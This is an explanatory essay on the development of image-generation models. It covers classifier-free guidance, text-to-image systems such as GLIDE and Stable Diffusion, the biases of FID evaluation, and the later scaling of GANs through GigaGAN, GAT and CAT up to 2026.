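Each location in the image grid has a query, which is a row of Q. Each token has a key and a value, which are the matching rows of K and V. The product of a query and a key measures how relevant that token is to that location, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a red cube beside a blue ball", locations on one side of the image can draw mainly on "red" and "cube", while those on the other side draw mainly on "blue" and "ball".

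Captions also called for a new form of guidance. ADM-G's classifier chose from a fixed list of classes, and no such list exists for free text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier altogether. During training, their program hides the label from the diffusion network in a random share of examples, so the network learns to denoise both with and without it. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. During sampling, the program makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

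$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here c is the label or caption, ∅ is a blank one, and s sets the strength. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for c, and at s = 3 the result is three times as far from the blank prediction.

The difference in brackets replaces the gradient of the missing classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption given an image is proportional to p(x_t | c)/p(x_t), so the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of log p(x_t | c) minus the gradient of log p(x_t). A trained diffusion network estimates both, up to a scaling factor, when it predicts noise. The difference only approximates a classifier's gradient, because a real network's predictions need not correspond to any actual classifier.

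On ImageNet at 128×128, light guidance (s = 1.3) lowered FID from 7.27 to 2.43, beating ADM-G's 2.97. At s = 5, the images lost so much variety that FID rose to 21.53. Strong guidance also tended to oversaturate the colours. The method needs two passes through the diffusion network per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than ADM-G's.

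Ho and Salimans had another reason to avoid classifiers. Pushing an image along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which fools a classifier with small changes that people don't notice. FID also relies on a classifier, so classifier guidance might have been improving the score more than the images. They showed that guidance could improve FID without any classifier gradients.

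A related problem appeared with captions when *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to guide a text-to-image diffusion model built on ADM. One was classifier-free guidance, and the other used gradients from CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well an image fits a caption. CLIP guidance got better CLIP scores, but human judges preferred classifier-free guidance for both realism and fit to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting flaws in the scoring network. A textbook-style account in *Generative Models* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the difference. A classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the right label, whereas a conditional diffusion model has to account for the whole image.

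### The COCO comparison and its confound

The usual test for text-to-image systems was COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The program generates images from COCO captions and computes the FID against the real photographs. None of the models in this table had trained on COCO itself:

| Model | Type | FID on COCO | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | GAN | 26.94 | 75M |
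| LDM, unguided | diffusion | 23.31 | 1.45B |
| LDM, guided | diffusion | 12.63 | 1.45B |
| GLIDE | diffusion | 12.24 | 6B |
| Make-A-Scene | autoregressive | 11.84 | 4B |

These figures come from Rombach and colleagues. Nichol and colleagues, who built GLIDE, describe a model of 3.5 billion parameters and an upsampler of 1.5 billion.

With guidance, the diffusion models had FIDs less than half the GAN's, but they were also much larger. The LDM had 19 times as many parameters as LAFITE, and GLIDE had 80 times as many, according to the table. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed *LAFITE* to make text-to-image training affordable. They adapted StyleGAN2 and trained it on 3.3 million captioned images using four V100s. The LDM was trained on LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images from the web. LAFITE also relied on CLIP, however, which had been trained on 400 million image-caption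 pairs.

Guidance also accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the LDM's FID was less than four points better than LAFITE's, despite the LDM's larger size. Guidance lowered the score by almost eleven more points.

The COCO scores from 2021 and 2022 could not separate the effect of diffusion from that of larger models and more data. Earlier text-to-image GANs don't resolve this, because they trained on public captioning datasets such as COCO, which are tiny next to a web-scale collection. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GAN LAFITE on COCO, its FID fell to 8.12, lower than any score in the table. LAFITE had an unfair advantage because it had trained on the kind of image used in the test, but its result does show that a GAN could follow captions when it had suitable data. A closer test came only in 2023, with the billion-parameter GigaGAN.

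### From GLIDE to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's DALL-E, the best-known text-to-image system of early 2021, was an autoregressive model rather than a GAN or a diffusion model. It represented an image as a sequence of discrete codes and predicted them one after another, as a language model predicts words. It had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million image-caption pairs.

GLIDE, also from OpenAI, provides a much better controlled comparison with DALL-E than the COCO table does. Nichol and colleagues trained it on DALL-E's dataset with roughly the same compute and fewer than half as many parameters. Human judges found GLIDE's images more realistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time and closer to the caption 69% of the time, even though each DALL-E image was the one CLIP scored highest out of many generated for that caption.

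Some of that lead came from DALL-E's image compressor, which blurred its pictures. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through the same compressor, GLIDE still won, but its win rates dropped to 66% and 61%. Rombach and colleagues measured the compressor's loss of quality separately. Photographs it reconstructed had an FID of 32.01, compared with about 1 for their own autoencoders with the same factor of 8. GLIDE took 15 seconds to make an image on an A100, and Nichol and colleagues noted that GANs remained better suited to real-time use.

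Two larger diffusion systems, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, followed in the spring of 2022. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats both, along with GLIDE, as landmarks of the field. But good text-to-image generation didn't depend on diffusion. Google's Parti, introduced that June, was autoregressive. So was Make-A-Scene, which had a better COCO score than either GLIDE or the LDM and used a version of classifier-free guidance itself. Latent diffusion achieved a similar score with a smaller model, which had 1.45 billion parameters to Make-A-Scene's 4 billion.

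Latent diffusion's lower computing requirements mattered most when the weights became public. OpenAI had released only a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE, trained on filtered data without images of people, and neither DALL-E 2 nor Imagen was available to download. In August 2022, Stability AI and its partners, who included members of Rombach's group, released Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that works on a code one-eighth the height and width of the image. For a 512×512 image, it denoises 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 pixel values.

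Training Stable Diffusion took a lot of computation. Its model card lists 150,000 hours on A100 chips. At the conversion rate that Rombach and colleagues use, 2.2 V100s to one A100, that is about 13,750 V100-days, or 14 times the figure for ADM-G. But running the released version required only a graphics card with about 10 GB of memory, which many gaming computers already had.

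## StyleGAN-XL, GigaGAN and GAT: what later GANs showed

When Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, nobody had published a GAN trained on billions of captioned images, so it was unclear whether GANs had lost because they could not handle that scale or because few people had tried it. Gwern Branwen's essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, written around the end of that year, argues for the second explanation.

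### Were GANs abandoned?

GANs' decline is usually blamed on unstable training. Branwen quotes Tom Goldstein, a machine-learning researcher, who noted that stable training routines for ImageNet did not appear until three years after the first GAN. Goldstein expected that DALL-E's larger and more varied dataset would have been extremely challenging for a GAN. Dhariwal and Nichol also thought that GANs were hard to scale, and added that GANs captured less variety. Goodfellow gave a milder explanation, telling Bauman that GANs got image generation started when nobody knew of a great alternative, and that methods without a second network later superseded them.

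Branwen replied that the evidence for instability came from old designs and small datasets. One counterexample was BigGAN, which Brock and colleagues had trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million photographs, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million. They used larger networks without retuning them, and the runs did not diverge. Branwen took this to mean that much of the instability came from training small models on datasets small enough to memorise. When he asked Brock why no larger BigGAN had followed, Brock said his research interests had changed.

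A volunteer group called Tensorfork, which included Branwen, provided a second example in 2020. It combined photographs, portraits and anime drawings into a set of about 110 million images and trained both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on it without labels. Neither diverged, but StyleGAN2 produced little more than suggestive blobs, and BigGAN's images were still poor when the run ended, partly because a bug set some of its initial weights to zero. These runs are weak evidence, because BigGAN's collapses on ImageNet came late in training and Tensorfork stopped far from convergence.

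Branwen's stronger argument was that nobody had properly compared how GANs and diffusion models scaled. Nichol and Dhariwal had plotted FID against compute for four diffusion models, but nobody had published such a curve for GANs, let alone one under matched conditions. Branwen also asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none. So in 2022 it had not been shown that diffusion scaled better, or that GANs would have kept up.

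### StyleGAN-XL and the biases of FID

A serious attempt to scale a GAN, *StyleGAN-XL* (by Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger), had already appeared in February 2022. Earlier efforts to train StyleGAN on ImageNet had gone badly, with an FID of 49.20 for StyleGAN2 at 256×256, and some researchers suspected that its design could not handle varied data. *StyleGAN-XL* blamed the training method instead. Its main change was to give the discriminator features from networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than raw pixels. The discriminator then didn't have to learn visual features from scratch while the generator was changing.

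They added their changes one at a time, and trained each version for 15 V100-days at 128×128:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 |
| Pretrained features and a shorter z | 22.98 |
| Pretrained class descriptions | 20.91 |
| Training from low to high resolution | 19.51 |
| Features from two kinds of network | 12.43 |
| Classifier guidance during training | 12.24 |

The pretrained features alone caused severe mode dropping. Images within a class looked nearly the same, and recall was only 0.004. Sauer and colleagues suspected that the network's learned descriptions of the classes had collapsed, so they started from ones taken from a pretrained classifier, which raised recall to 0.15. The idea in the last row comes from ADM-G, but StyleGAN-XL uses the classifier during training rather than generation.

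After full training, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 2.30 on ImageNet at 256×256, well below ADM-G's 4.59 and the guided LDM's 3.60. Its recall was 0.53, almost twice BigGAN-deep's and about the same as ADM-G's, but below the 0.63 of ADM without guidance. At 512×512 it matched ADM's best score after 400 V100-days of training, compared with ADM's 1,914, not counting the compute used to train StyleGAN-XL's pretrained networks.

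By the field's standard score, a GAN led again less than a year after "Diffusion Models Beat GANs". But FID also relies on a network trained to classify ImageNet, which gives an advantage to a generator whose discriminator was pretrained on the same classes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed how large this effect can be. They selected a subset of images from a trained StyleGAN2 so that the classifier detected "seat belts", "bow ties" and other ImageNet classes as often as in real photographs. For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although no image had changed. The distance measured with features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, barely changed, from 2.76 to 2.74. They also describe a small GAN with an ImageNet-pretrained discriminator that had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but did worse with human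 judges.

Sauer and colleagues had anticipated the problem and computed a second FID with an untrained network. StyleGAN-XL still scored better, at 7.06 against 11.86 for a guided ADM with an upsampler. Its lead therefore probably didn't come entirely from the bias, though a score from an untrained network can't replace human judgments of the images.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran the large human test that the field had lacked. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at single images, either real or generated by one of 41 models, and judged whether each was real. The more errors they made, the more realistic the model. Diffusion models came out ahead of GANs on ImageNet, bedrooms and CIFAR-10, and the two were level on faces. FID often ranked them the other way round. Bedrooms give the clearest case:

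| Bedrooms | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projected GAN | 1.52 | 14% |
| ADM | 1.90 | 39% |
| StyleGAN | 2.35 | 22% |

Projected GAN, which introduced the discriminator design that StyleGAN-XL uses, had the best FID of the three, but its images were the easiest to recognise as fake. Stein and colleagues found that FID was not simply rewarding GANs for greater variety. When they replaced FID's ImageNet classifier with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, the scores agreed much better with human judgement. The FIDs of 2021 and 2022 had therefore understated how far ahead diffusion was in realism.

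### GigaGAN: a billion parameters and web-scale data

StyleGAN-XL had only 166 million parameters and took class labels as input. In March 2023, Kang, Zhu and colleagues ran the test that Branwen had asked for. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, they trained GigaGAN on LAION2B-en and COYO-700M, two web collections of captioned images.

The GigaGAN paper's first result supports the usual account. Making a text-conditioned StyleGAN2 5.7 times larger destabilized training and worsened FID on 64×64 images from 29.91 to 34.07. BigGAN's results on JFT-300M had suggested that more data and larger networks would stabilize GAN training, but here a larger network made things worse despite plentiful data.

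Kang and colleagues traced part of the trouble to StyleGAN2's convolutions. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in an image and for every caption, which is enough for faces but not for anything a user might describe. GigaGAN therefore stores a bank of N filters in each layer and mixes them to suit the caption:

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_i \cdot \text{softmax}\left(W^\top w + b\right)_i$$

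Here w is the style vector, which now depends on the caption as well as on z, and W and b are learned. The layer computes this mixture once per image, so extra filters add capacity with little extra computation.

GigaGAN also added attention between parts of the image and cross-attention to the words of the prompt, as latent diffusion does. Ordinary attention made training collapse, probably because a small change in its input can change its output by an unlimited amount, which makes the discriminator's feedback to the generator erratic. GigaGAN's attention compares locations by the distance between their features, which limits such changes.

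Another fault was that the generator's early, low-resolution layers did almost nothing, whatever the prompt. The team made the generator output its image at five sizes, from 4×4 to 64×64, and had the discriminator score each size separately, which gave the early layers their own feedback. They also trained the discriminator to use captions by giving it real photographs with the wrong caption, labeled as fakes. With these changes and losses based on CLIP, a larger model finally produced better images than a smaller one.

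The full system has 1.0 billion parameters, about a third of them in a second GAN that enlarges 64×64 images to 512×512. Kang and colleagues compared it with other text-to-image systems:

| Model | Type | Parameters | FID on COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | GAN | 75M | 26.94 | 0.02 |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 5.5B | 10.39 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 0.9B | 9.62 | 2.9 |
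| GigaGAN | GAN | 1.0B | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Imagen | diffusion | 3.0B | 7.27 | 9.1 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the closest match to GigaGAN. It is about the same size, also learned from web-scale data, and took 6,250 A100-days to train, compared with 4,783 for GigaGAN. Their scores are close, which suggests that most of the gap between LAFITE and the diffusion models of 2021 came from size and data rather than the adversarial method.

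GigaGAN had a better FID than DALL-E 2, but Kang and colleagues wrote that its image quality was not yet comparable. Given prompts from the DALL-E 2 paper, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, GigaGAN produced images that were less realistic and followed the text less closely. Stein and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the ImageNet version of GigaGAN, which had a better FID than most diffusion models but much less variety within each class.

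### R3GAN and GAT: simpler losses and a rule for scaling

GigaGAN proved that a large GAN could work, but it needed a long list of special fixes. R3GAN, the system introduced in "The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!", went in the other direction and replaced most of the accumulated tricks with a better loss. An ordinary discriminator scores each image by itself. R3GAN's loss pairs every generated image with a real one and looks only at the difference between their scores:

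$$L_G = \log\left(1 + e^{D(x) - D(G(z))}\right), \qquad L_D = \log\left(1 + e^{D(G(z)) - D(x)}\right)$$

The discriminator can now give any number as a score, with higher numbers meaning "more real". The loss is meant to reduce mode dropping. In the earlier example, the generator makes only four of ten kinds of image, so in 60% of the pairs the real image belongs to a missing kind. The discriminator can safely give that image a very high score because no fake resembles it. The gap between the real and fake scores therefore stays wide in those pairs, which keeps the generator's loss high even if its own images look perfect. The loss still doesn't direct the generator towards the missing kinds, but it makes it harder for the generator to settle without producing them. R3GAN also penalises the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images.

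In September 2025, Hyun, Lee and Heo of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea combined this kind of loss with a latent space and transformers, both of which had worked well in diffusion models. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2026) describes their system, GAT. Its generator and discriminator are plain transformers that work on the same 32×32×4 codes as a latent diffusion model. The generator turns 64 random numbers and a class label into a code in one pass, and a fixed decoder turns the code into an image.

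Hyun and colleagues found, as GigaGAN's designers had, that the generator's early layers did little. To fix this, they borrowed from diffusion. The generator outputs four versions of the image from successive depths, and they add the most noise to the earliest version and none to the last before passing them to the discriminator. Heavy noise hides everything except the rough layout, so the early layers have to get only that right.

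Enlarging GAT with unchanged settings made it diverge. Diffusion transformers, by contrast, can keep the same settings at every size. To see why width matters, consider a single layer that computes f = w·x from an input x with C channels. If the loss has gradient g with respect to f, one training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηgx. The output for the same input then changes by

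$$\Delta f = -\eta g \lVert x \rVert^2 \approx -\eta g C$$

because each channel has a variance of about 1. A network twice as wide therefore changes its output about twice as much per step. In a GAN this is dangerous, because each network learns from the other and needs the other not to move too fast. The remedy is to make the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. The small GAT has 384 channels and a rate of 0.0004, and the next size up has 768 channels and a rate of 0.0002. When Hyun and colleagues trained the second model with the first one's rate, its FID, measured on 5,000 images, was 56.72 instead of 15.61.

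With this rule, larger models were consistently better. After 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, FID was 15.2 for the small model, 9.5 and 4.6 for the two middle sizes, and 4.0 for the largest. Hyun and colleagues fitted a power law in which FID scales as compute^−0.456, so each doubling of compute cuts FID by about 27%. This is the GAN scaling curve that Branwen had found missing, although it is based on only four models, as was Nichol and Dhariwal's curve.

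After 60 epochs, the largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass, slightly better than StyleGAN-XL's 2.30. The best one-pass model in the comparison that wasn't a GAN was MeanFlow, which scored 3.43 after 240 epochs. MeanFlow is a flow model, a close relative of diffusion that moves noise towards an image along a continuous path. It learns the path's average direction, so it can go from noise to image in one step. The best diffusion models in the comparison scored 1.42 and 1.35, but they took 250 steps with two passes each. On one graphics card, GAT took 0.08 seconds per image and a diffusion transformer of similar size took 15 seconds.

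Some of GAT's quality comes from a non-adversarial part of its training, in which the discriminator learns to match the features of DINOv2. Without this, the small model's FID after ten epochs was 51.43 instead of 30.09. But FID does not use DINOv2, and GAT also did well on a version of FID that uses CLIP, scoring 1.86 to StyleGAN-XL's 2.62 and MeanFlow's 3.17. Its recall of 0.57 was the highest of the three. GAT did less well at generating images from text. A version trained on COCO captions had an FID of 7.98, slightly better than LAFITE's 8.12 but worse than the 5.4 of a diffusion transformer with 50 steps.

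GigaGAN and GAT support part of each explanation. GANs can scale, so Branwen was right that nobody had shown otherwise. But both teams found that simply making a GAN larger did not work, and they had to find out why first. Diffusion researchers could usually enlarge a model and expect it to train. That difference would have discouraged people from trying large GANs even if nothing in principle prevented them from working.

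### GANs and diffusion in 2026

In May 2026 the same team beat GAT's record with a successor, CAT, described in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026). They had noticed that a generator's intermediate outputs could each look realistic yet show different pictures, so later layers redrew the image instead of refining it. CAT penalises the difference between each intermediate output and the final one. After 60 epochs it reached an FID of 1.56, generating each image in one pass. An improved MeanFlow reached 1.72 after 800 epochs, and CAT used about a seventeenth of its training compute. CAT also trained stably without GAT's reduced learning rates. Its discriminator stayed small while the generator grew, so GAT's rule may be only one of several ways to keep the two networks in balance.

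One-step methods from outside the GAN family improved just as quickly. Also in May, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported an FID of 1.29. In October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reported a lower FID in one pass than two of the best multi-step diffusion models. GANs have therefore lost their most distinctive advantage, because other models can now also generate good images in a single pass.

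Such small differences in FID may also mean little. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compared generators using 14 image encoders, on a scale where real photographs score 1. The best previously released ImageNet model scored about 2.05, and the paper's one-step model reached 1.30. By this broader measure, even models with excellent FIDs still scored worse than real photographs.

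Adversarial training has become a common way to speed up diffusion models. Distillation trains a fast "student" network to do in one step what a diffusion "teacher" does in many. A discriminator helps because it scores only the finished image, so the student doesn't have to follow the teacher's path. Most earlier methods added an adversarial loss to some heavier objective, but Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, used only the adversarial loss. They started from the weights of SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion, and trained them against a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones. On 10,000 COCO captions, the one-step student had an FID of 11.03, better than its many-step teacher.

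The student begins as a competent image generator, so it avoids the hardest part of GAN training, but the old problems remain. When Li and colleagues used ordinary transformer layers in their discriminator, training collapsed, which they attributed to the same property of attention that had caused problems in GigaGAN. After they fixed this, quality rose quickly and then slowly declined. The discriminator received a fixed random mixture of image features, and the generator had apparently learned to produce images whose flaws didn't show up in that mixture. Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps stopped the decline.

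Diffusion remains a leading design in 2026, but autoregressive models compete strongly with it. Among the multi-step ImageNet models that Hyun and colleagues list in their GAT paper, the best diffusion model has an FID of 1.13 and the best autoregressive model has 1.24. MAR, a hybrid of the two approaches, scores 1.55. It predicts an image piece by piece like a language model but uses a small diffusion network to produce each piece. In text-to-image generation, Li and colleagues still treat diffusion and flow models as the standard that faster methods have to match. These comparisons cover research models with published designs, so they don't show which approach the leading commercial generators use.
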